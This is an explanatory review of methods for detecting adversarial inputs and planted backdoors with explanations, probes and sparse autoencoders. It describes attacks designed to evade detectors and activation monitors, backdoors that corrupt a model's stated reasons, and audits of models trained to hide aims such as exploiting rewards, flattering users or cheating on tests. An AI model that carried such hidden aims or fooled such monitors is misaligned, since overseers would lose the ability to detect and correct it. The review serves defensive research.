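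AUROC hides much of this because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would raise far too many alarms to be practical. Against Carlini–Wagner on DenseNet, ML-LOO had a slightly higher AUROC than its rival (0.977 versus 0.966) but caught fewer attacks at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

Fidel and colleagues compared their results only with published figures for other detectors on different attacks. One of these detectors used no explanations. It added noise to the input and measured how the output scores changed, and it caught 99.1 per cent of the images from one form of PGD with 0.2 per cent false alarms.

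Some detectors do not use the protected model. *FeatureLens* (2025) calculates 51 statistics describing an image's texture, edges and other features, and passes them to a small classifier. Its test scenarios do not include an adaptive attacker, but it reports high accuracy on both familiar and new attacks. Anyone proposing an attribution-based detector should therefore compare it with simple image statistics as well as with other methods that examine the network.

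### Independent tests

When other researchers tried attribution-based detection, the results depended heavily on the measure, threshold and dataset. Bhusal and colleagues tested the spread of attributions on images altered with PGD. They caught about 94 per cent of the altered images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and more than 99 per cent of the alarms were correct, but they had to choose the measure and threshold separately for each dataset. Using the median absolute deviation, another measure of spread, they classified MNIST images as altered when the value was high and CIFAR-10 images as altered when it was low, although Yang and colleagues had described a wider spread as a general sign of attack.

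Simple gradients separated harmless from altered images, but integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, did not. Bhusal and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable for larger images and for attacks of mixed confidence. They did not test an adaptive attacker, but one of the two security experts they interviewed warned that such an attacker could influence the distribution of attributions.

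*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) re-examines AmI, a detector of adversarial examples in face recognition that attracted attention in 2018. AmI is based on the assumption that a correct identification should rest on features people can name, such as eyes, nose and mouth. It strengthens the neurons associated with these features, weakens the others and raises an alarm if the network then identifies a different person.

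AmI's developers reported that it caught 97 and 98 per cent of images in two versions of an attack that adds a patch to the picture, but Ma and Ye measured 19 and 40 per cent with the default settings. They reproduced the original figures only by adjusting one setting, whose best value differed between types of attack, and an operator does not know in advance which attack to expect. The results also seemed to change with the operating system and software framework, although that comparison involved only a few images.

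The original test set contained only altered images, so it could not reveal false alarms. In another experiment, Ma and Ye chose a setting at which AmI caught all 1,320 successful attacks but also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 inputs that the model had classified correctly. Those inputs came from failed attacks, so the result is not an ordinary false-alarm rate, but a detector that flags nearly everything gives an operator little information. Nicholas Carlini, who co-designed the Carlini–Wagner attack, had already reported in 2019 that AmI did not withstand that attack. At Ma and Ye's adjusted setting, AmI caught three examples that it had missed at the default setting, but they did not test it against an attacker who knew about the adjustment.

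An unusual attribution does not necessarily mean that an attack has succeeded. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested cybersecurity classifiers built from many decision trees, including XGBoost, a common classifier of this kind. One attack hardly affected XGBoost's predictions, which scored about 0.98 for robustness on a scale from 0 to 1, but its SHAP attributions scored only 0.06 to 0.16 for stability on the same scale. An alarm based on attributions might therefore warn that someone is probing the system, but it could also interrupt a correct decision.

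### Tracing the path of a decision

More recent detectors record how a decision passes through the network. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea from computer forensics, where investigators reconstruct an intrusion from a log of files and processes. For each input, DeepProv builds a graph, a set of points joined by links, that records which neurons the input activates, how strongly, and which weights connect them. A second neural network then learns to tell the graphs of harmless inputs from those of altered ones.

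Ben Hmida and colleagues applied DeepProv to image classifiers and malware detectors. Its graph classifiers distinguished the different kinds of input with 99 per cent accuracy. The explanation comes after this step, when an attribution method identifies the neurons and links that most influenced the graph classifier's decision. DeepProv then repairs the original model by switching off some of these neurons or moving their activations towards the values typical of harmless inputs.

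On a CIFAR-10 classifier under PGD attack, the repair raised accuracy from 3 to 63 per cent but lowered accuracy on harmless images from 88 to 85 per cent. For this network, an added detector decided which inputs needed the repair, so the benefit depends on detection. A repair also works best against the attack used to develop it. For example, one based on the Square attack raised the same network's accuracy under PGD to only 11 per cent. None of the tests involved an adaptive attacker.

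Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, developed the graphs into a dedicated detector. When they trained and tested it on the same type of attack, its accuracy and AUROC on CIFAR-10 exceeded 96 per cent for all six attacks. However, the attacks could change each colour value by up to 30 per cent of its full range, compared with about 3 per cent in Yang and colleagues' mixed-confidence PGD test, and larger changes are probably easier to detect. Each test used only 200 harmless images, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means two false alarms. The researchers also tested whether a detector trained on attacks with full access to the model could recognise attacks without it, and vice versa. They did not test an attacker who knew about NeuroTrace.

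They compared NeuroTrace with CIGA, a 2024 detector that selects important neurons using layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the grouped heatmaps of Lapuschkin and colleagues. NeuroTrace instead keeps every neuron whose activation exceeds a threshold, regardless of its relevance score. It performed better than CIGA, which suggests that selecting neurons by attribution may discard useful evidence. But NeuroTrace also trains on examples of attacks, while CIGA learns only from harmless inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting neurons by attribution.

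### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker has to deceive the model and the detector with the same input. Some researchers expect the calculations behind explanations to make this difficult. *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (2023) argues that an adaptive attack on its relevance-based detector would be very hard because one step is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot directly calculate how a small change in the input affects the result. Fidel and colleagues make a similar point about Shapley values.

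This argument is weak because some attacks need no such calculation. The Boundary attack, which Yang and colleagues included in their tests, uses only the model's decisions. Yang and colleagues also criticised an earlier detector for relying on a second neural network, since an attacker could deceive both networks at once. The same objection applies to SHAP signatures and to the graph classifiers in DeepProv and NeuroTrace.

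*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests a detector that examines a network's internal features against adaptive attackers, using four attacks aimed at the classifier and detector together. Replacing a model can make any detector that depends on its internals useless, so the researchers adapted an existing detector to a new classifier. Across all tests, the adapted detector ranked attacks above harmless images better than a detector trained from scratch, though the latter remained competitive when very little training data was available. These results support reusing detectors, but they are no evidence that attributions withstand an adaptive attacker, because the detector does not use attributions.

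*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) provides a mathematical guarantee for explanations of a classifier that takes a vote among predictions, each based on a small random group of features. If an attacker changes the classifier's answer by altering at most $T$ features, at least $r$ of the altered features must be among the $e$ features that the explanation ranks highest. The value of $r$ depends on the input, $T$ and $e$.

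The guarantee holds because an attacker can change only the votes of groups containing an altered feature. To change the outcome, the altered features must influence enough votes, which raises their importance scores. The guarantee therefore also covers attackers who know the method, as long as they stay within the limit. The method is better suited to attacks that change a few words of a text than to those that faintly change every pixel of an image. Operators cannot use it to determine whether an attack has occurred, since every input has some highest-ranked features. It is mainly useful for narrowing the search once there is another reason for suspicion.

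### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that a system receives a million inputs, of which 10 are attacks, and that its detector catches 99 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It will catch about 10 attacks and flag about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless inputs. The probability that an alarm is real is

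$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times 10}{0.99\times 10+0.01\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. The same detector is much more useful where attacks are common, as they may be for a filter that checks suspicious e-mail attachments.

| Attacks per million inputs | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
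| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be real in the first case, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. None of these studies tested enough harmless inputs to establish a rate that low. Fidel and colleagues had one of the larger test sets, with 9,339 harmless CIFAR-10 images. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on all of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

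These numbers make automatic shutdown hard to justify when attacks are rare. The car in the earlier example, which reads 1,000 signs a day, would stop for false alarms every day but encounter an attack only once in 100 days on average. Stopping suddenly on a motorway is dangerous. An attacker could also set off alarms to disable the system. Shutdown makes more sense where stopping is safe and causes little disruption, and a missed attack would be disastrous.

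Having a person review every alarm avoids unnecessary stops but takes a lot of time. At two minutes each, 10,000 alarms would take about 333 hours, more than eight working weeks, to find about ten attacks. A reviewer who has dismissed 999 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one too. The explanation that triggered the alarm may not help the reviewer much. When Bhusal and colleagues showed two experts heatmaps of harmless and altered images, one saw little difference between them.

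A detector can instead trigger a mild automatic response, such as slowing down, taking another picture or comparing the sign with a map. If a second check also had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and made its mistakes independently of the first, only about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, few enough for a person to review. But the same unusual, harmless input may well set off both checks, so the operator has to measure their combined false-alarm rate on real traffic.

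## Can explanations find a backdoor planted in a model?

A defender can look for a backdoor by checking the whole model before use or by checking each input during use. Correctly assessing the model before use protects every later decision, but the test data normally lack the trigger, so explanations of decisions on those data show nothing wrong. During use, an attack has to include the trigger, so an explanation can reveal it, although most alarms will still be false where attacks are rare.

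An operator can return a suspicious model to its supplier, but rejecting a suspicious input leaves the backdoor in place, so an attacker can try to use it again.

### Three early methods and their assumptions

Activation clustering is based on the idea that when a network gives two images the same label for different reasons, its internal activations should differ. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tested it on a road-sign classifier whose training data contained stop signs with a sticky note, labelled as speed limits. The network recognises a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but it gives the altered stop sign the same label because it detects a stop sign and a note.

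The method trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example. For each label, it compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and splits the examples into two groups. Clean data also end up in two groups, so a further test has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to remove a group, train a new network on the rest and let it classify the removed examples:

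$$\text{score}=\frac{l}{p}$$

Here $l$ is the number of removed examples that the new network gives their original label, and $p$ is the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 suggests poisoning. Across ten classes, the scores were between 0 and 0.13 when the class contained poisoned examples and at least 3.5 when it did not.

With a tenth of the data poisoned, the method separated poisoned from legitimate handwritten digits with 99.97 per cent accuracy. Grouping the raw images in the same way was only 58.6 per cent accurate, so the useful evidence was in the activations. People could also check the result easily, because a mosaic of images from the suspicious group showed stop signs with sticky notes under the label "speed limit".

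Activation clustering requires the training data, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has. It also assumes that poisoned examples form a distinct group in the activations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

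*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) checks individual images for triggers while the model is running. It uses a heatmap to find the region that contributed most to the output, then pastes that region onto 100 harmless images. A trigger should change how the model classifies many of those images, because the attacker designed it to work on any picture, whereas a piece of an ordinary object should rarely do so. A large region might also change the output by covering up the object, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in the same place.

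On a face-recognition network, SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks and raised false alarms on about 0.3 per cent of harmless images. It did less well on a road-sign detector backdoored to classify stop signs with a yellow flower on them as warning signs. There it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 ordinary stop signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the detector's coarser heatmaps. They also tested attackers who knew about SentiNet, and found that hiding the trigger from the heatmap tended to weaken the attack.

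SentiNet assumes that the trigger is small, in one piece and effective on any image. It is also slow. The researchers estimated that, on the hardware of the time, it would cause a delay of about 2.5 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 35 metres.

Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, judges the finished model without the training data or any example of an attack. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign any image to that class:

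$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\bigl(f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta),\,t\bigr)+\lambda\,|m|$$

In this formula, $\Delta$ is the pattern on the patch and $m$ is a mask that determines where, and how strongly, the pattern covers the image $x$. The loss $\ell$ is small when the network $f$ outputs $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large patch. Making the network classify every image as "speed limit" normally takes a large patch. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, the network probably has a backdoor leading to that class. The patch is in effect a counterfactual explanation for the whole model, and it may resemble the trigger.

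This approach works only if the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods miss triggers that change the style of the whole image, because no small patch reproduces them.

### Can people find a known backdoor?

All three methods produce their results automatically. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whether explanations help people find backdoors, using 12 that were planted in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

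Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles that altered the whole picture, such as wood grain. The other four were everyday objects. A fork in a photograph, for instance, made the network more likely to answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time, and the objects 31 to 43 per cent. Every trigger was plainly visible, because the aim was to test tools for human oversight. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

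Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME and several based on Shapley values. They ran the methods on images that already contained the patch, an advantage a real inspector would not have, and measured how closely each heatmap matched the patch's true position. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the model.

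Most of the attribution methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, did so consistently across the two networks tested. LIME and a few others were modestly better on average. This is a poor result for attributions, though it concerns the match between the whole heatmap and the patch. A heatmap might mark the patch clearly and still score badly because it also marks much of the background.

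The researchers then tested nine tools that need no images containing the trigger. These tools generate or assemble pictures that push the network towards a chosen class, in the hope that the pictures resemble the trigger. For each backdoor, participants saw ten pictures from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. A hundred people tested each tool, and another hundred saw the pictures from all nine.

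No single tool led participants to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none helped much with the style triggers. TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, was one of the weakest. Combining all nine tools gave the best result, but its lead was not statistically significant. Pictures based on individual neurons were less helpful than pictures based on the network's output for the target class, perhaps because a trigger usually activates many neurons together.

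The task was easier than a real inspection in several ways. The tools were directed at the class that the backdoor produced, whereas an inspector would have to consider all 1,000 classes. Participants also had a list that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors create unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults. The task was harder in one way, because participants could not test their guesses. An engineer who suspected that a fork was the trigger could add forks to some photographs and check the output.

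### Stated reasons that do not fit the input

A language model used as a classifier can state a reason for its label. Even if the reason is invented, it can help to detect an attack. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, measure whether the stated reason is about the input. Suppose a trigger makes a model label a negative film review as positive. If the attacker has tampered only with the label, the model has to justify calling the review positive, and its reason will probably have little in common with the text.

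Their method, Groundedness Drift, asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary of its reason. The score is

$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{lex}}(x,r),\,G_{\text{tfidf}}(x,r)\}$$

where $x$ is the input and $r$ the stated reason. $G_{\text{lex}}$ is the share of content words in the reason that also occur in the input. $G_{\text{tfidf}}$ compares the reason with each clause of the input, giving more weight to rarer words, and takes the highest similarity. The score is therefore 0 when the reason uses only words from the input and 1 when the two have nothing in common.

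Suppose a review reads "The plot drags and the acting is wooden". If the model answers "negative" and gives the reason "The acting is wooden and the plot drags", every content word comes from the review and the score is 0. With a trigger in the text, the model might answer "positive" and give the reason "The acting is charming and the story moves quickly". Only one of the five content words, "acting", occurs in the review, so $G_{\text{lex}}$ is 0.20. If all words have equal weight and we ignore the trigger, $G_{\text{tfidf}}$ is about 0.22 and the score is 0.78.

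An operator needs 256 harmless examples to use the method, but doesn't need to access the model's internals or know the trigger. The operator uses the examples to measure how high the score normally is for each label, then sends an input for review if its score exceeds nearly all the normal scores for the label the model gives it.

Liu and Zou tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on five datasets: two of film reviews and one each of questions, online comments and news articles. They planted backdoors using four families of attack, whose triggers ranged from rare nonsense words to natural-looking sentences. They trained three models for each of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. Before any check, the models gave the attacker's label to at least 98.7 per cent of inputs with a trigger, but still classified 84 to 97 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly.

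The AUROC was at least 0.94 in 39 of the 40 settings, and at most about 10 per cent of attacks passed the check in each of those settings. The false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7 per cent. The exception was Qwen on news articles with a natural-looking trigger sentence, where the AUROC was 0.75 and half the attacks passed. Mistral had an AUROC of 0.996 in the same setting, so the trigger alone does not explain the low score. When the researchers sampled five reasons per input from one of the Qwen models and used the highest score, the AUROC rose to 0.975, but this took five times as many queries.

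The false-alarm figures may be somewhat too low because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers set the cut-offs for this comparison on the same harmless inputs they used to count false alarms. In the smaller test with five reasons per input, they set the cut-offs on separate examples, and the false-alarm rate reached 7 per cent for one version of the method.

Asking for reasons was not enough by itself. Another detector in the comparison, Chain-of-Scrutiny, checks whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, and in most settings it missed more than 90 per cent of attacks. An invented reason can support a wrong answer, so this check can miss an attack. The explanation's overlap with the input exposed the attack. Groundedness Drift therefore works partly because the explanation is unfaithful, in that the model does not mention the trigger and gives a reason that does not fit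 the text.

That advantage depends on the attacker not manipulating the stated reasons. In a separate test with Qwen on news articles, Liu and Zou planted backdoors that targeted the reasons as well, and the AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. For three of the four attack families it was below 0.5, which means attacks tended to look more normal than harmless inputs.

They then added a second check, in which the model quotes the passages that support its label. The model then classifies the quotations alone, the article without them, and separate parts of the article. If only the full text gets the original label, something other than the quoted evidence may be responsible. The table gives the range over the four attack families.

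| | Overlap score alone | With the extra check |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.37–0.57 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Attacks that pass at 10% false alarms | 69–92% | 46–63% |
| Attacks that pass at 20% false alarms | 46–86% | 43–51% |

The extra check recovered only part of the loss, even when it flagged a fifth of all harmless articles. It also took nine or ten queries per harmless article on average. The result was weak partly because the compromised model has to judge its own evidence, and a quotation may include the trigger. Liu and Zou suggest using an independent model as the judge, which would cost more. Their results support using the method in a safety-critical application to select inputs for human review, but not to approve inputs automatically.

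### Comparing an input with trusted examples

Another way to judge an input is to examine how the model's output depends on its weights, disregarding the model's statements about itself. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask how far examples that the operator trusts can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. Like the rankings of influential training examples that Adebayo and colleagues tested, the method explains an output through other examples, but it needs only a small trusted set and does not require knowledge of the training data.

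The software changes the model's weights slightly, many times over. Each time, it records the loss, a measure of how badly the altered model reproduces a given label, for the new input and for every trusted example. If the model recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, a change that disturbs its recognition of wings should raise the loss on both. An image that the model calls an aeroplane because of a trigger should react to different changes. A simple form of the score is

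$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\operatorname{corr}_{w}\bigl[\ell(z;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the trusted set, $w$ stands for the slightly altered weights and $\hat y$ is the label that the original model gave to $x$. The correlation shows whether the two losses $\ell$ rise and fall together. A low average makes the input suspicious.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this difference. An attacker has to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the backdoor must rely mainly on weight changes that hardly affect decisions on those inputs. Trusted examples and attacks should therefore react to different weight changes. Preserving accuracy lets the backdoor pass an accuracy test, but it also helps this method find the backdoor, although the separation is incomplete in practice.

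They compared the method with seven established defences on image classifiers, using 25 combinations of attack and dataset, including German road signs. Some defences repair the model and others reject inputs, so the researchers used a common measure called the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})+1}{2}$$

The first difference is the fall in the attack's success rate, and the second is the fall in accuracy on harmless inputs. The score is 0.5 for a defence that changes neither, and 0.93 for one that reduces attack success by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 4.

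The best version of functional attribution that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best established defence. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.77, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 0.50 against five of the seven attacks, which means it achieved nothing against them. These averages are for 5 per cent of the training data being poisoned. At 0.1 per cent, functional attribution scored only 0.63 and the best established defence 0.59.

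The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best rating for the methods that reject inputs, including their own. An operator who has never seen the attack cannot choose the cut-off this way and should expect a somewhat worse result.

On language models, they compared the method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The AUROC figures below are for a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters.

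| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, short training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed trigger, longer training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Trigger based on meaning | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor designed to evade activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The trigger based on meaning was a user biography that identified the person as a software engineer, so there was no fixed phrase to find. Functional attribution had its clearest advantage on this trigger. The last row shows that functional attribution can still work when the attacker has targeted other detectors, but it doesn't cover an attacker who tries to evade functional attribution itself.

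The method requires far more computation than a single run of the model. It also needs trusted examples in which both the output and the way the model reached it are normal, and checking labels alone cannot confirm this. The researchers therefore suggest first using an activation-based detector that needs little computation, then applying functional attribution to the inputs it flags.

### Reconstructing the trigger of a language model

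A patch search like Neural Cleanse's is impractical for a large language model, because a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows an enormous number of possible phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by using language models' tendency to memorise training data. Its scanner checks a model as a whole before use and does not require an example of the trigger.

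First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and records how the model continues, repeating this with 510 text-generation settings. Models with backdoors often reproduced examples from the poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

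Next, it places each candidate fragment $x$ in front of some ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and the Greek letters are weights. A low total suggests a trigger. The first term is low when the model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt, which suggests that it handles the fragment separately. The second is low when the model becomes unusually certain about what to write next. The third is low when the model's normal answer to the prompt has become improbable.

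Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour. It does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner missed backdoors when it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low.

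The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) names a low false-alarm rate as one of the two central requirements for such a scanner, so the rate needs to be tested on many more clean models.

The 47 models also contained only two different backdoors, both with fixed phrases as triggers. The final check measured similarity between answers to detect the repeated sentence and used a code analyser to detect insecure code. A backdoor with some other effect would need another measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to triggers that vary with context.

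*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a reason for caution about relying on memorisation to reveal a trigger. Its researchers sampled 512 outputs from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. They did not run the complete scanner, but its later steps cannot find a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

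Triggers based on meaning are also hard to find with other methods. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals. They already knew what the backdoor made the model do, which most defenders would not know. The approach worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A model with a hidden aim may not need a trigger, and detecting that aim requires different methods.

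Engineers who know a backdoor's trigger may still not know how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed phrase. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. An engineer who disabled only the features that best detected the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

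Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. A buyer who cannot rule out such a backdoor by examining the model has to rely on knowing who trained it, what data they used, and who could have altered it since.

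## Can looking inside a language model reveal behaviour it does not show?

A language model working as an agent can run programs, change files and send commands to other computers, whereas a road-sign classifier only gives one answer per picture. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists critical national infrastructure as one setting where such agents may work. An agent maintaining a power company's servers could pass every test and still have an aim that its developers had not noticed or that someone had planted.

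Behavioural tests cover only the situations the testers thought of. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, using probes or sparse autoencoders, and read the reasoning that many models write before they act.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

For each token of a text, every layer of a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers. A probe turns these activations into a single score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the simplest kind as

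$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{\top}x_j,\qquad\text{with an alarm if }\;\sigma\bigl(f(S)+b\bigr)>\tau$$

Here $S$ is a text of $n$ tokens, and $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ in one of the model's middle layers. For each token, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list $w$ and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over all tokens and adds a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe's outputs match the labels on a set of examples.

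To train a probe, the developer needs labelled examples of what it should detect. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on requests for help with cyberattacks to detect a model's secret loyalty to a foreign government.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to describe any list of activations $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

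$$\sum_{x}\Bigl(\lVert x-D\,f(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1\Bigr),\qquad f(x)=\max(0,\,Ex+c)$$

The matrix $E$ and the constants $c$ turn the activations into feature strengths $f(x)$, most of which should be zero. The matrix $D$ then approximately reconstructs the original activations from those strengths. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features to keep few of them active. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

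A person or another language model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If a feature called "criticism of government regulation" is active during an unrelated conversation, an auditor can investigate why. However, the name is only a hypothesis. A feature that accompanies a behaviour also may not cause it, as *LLM Forensics* showed in its attempts to disable language-switching backdoors.

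### Probes in deployed models

Google uses probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Using a second language model of similar ability to check every request could double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations the first model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than one ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor's.

The simple averaging probe can miss a short harmful request in a long text. Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 tokens, of which ten consecutive tokens belong to a harmful request and score 5 each, while the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, which $\sigma$ converts to 0.28 if $b$ is zero, so the prompt looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe instead computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. In this example, the highest average would be 5 and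 the final score 0.99.

The researchers trained the probes on short prompts but also tested them on very long ones. The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which monitored the prompts by reading them.

| | Averaging probe | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
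| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attack requests missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Disguised attack requests missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The ten-token probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on this measure. A combined system, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to Flash, did better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

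These results are good enough for a first filter, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

A newer probe did much better than a language-model monitor. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built it for Reflection AI's model Beam and trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations in which agents used tools. Some of the scenarios were quite elaborate, such as a simulated server at a power plant. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's roughly 500 billion, and updates its score at every token, taking earlier tokens into account.

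The probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7 per cent. Both were set to flag at most 5 per cent of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6 per cent.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. The share that succeeded fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, if every attack the probe flagged by the end of the model's answer counts as blocked. A replay cannot show how attackers would adapt to the probe. Another language model supplied the labels, so the figures measure agreement with its judgement of what is harmful.

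Both probes look mainly for misuse, which a careful reader could also find in the text of the request or the answer. Detecting a model's own misconduct is harder because the developer may have few real examples to train on. OpenAI nevertheless uses probes for this purpose. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its agents inside the company. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a language model that reviews suspicious activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

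### Audits of models with a hidden aim

Researchers can test whether auditors are able to find concealed behaviour by planting it in a model without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the aim of exploiting its reward, the score that guides a model's training, instead of doing what the score was meant to encourage. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Three of four teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

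That result is encouraging, but it comes from four teams auditing one model, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent in place of human auditors and increased the number of models from one to 56.

Each of these models had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One gave answers that subtly favoured Russia's interests, another agreed with users who were wrong, and a third cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The researchers implanted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with fictional documents that described the model as behaving this way. They then used one of two methods to train the models to resist questions about their behaviour. One method produced much more secretive models than the other.

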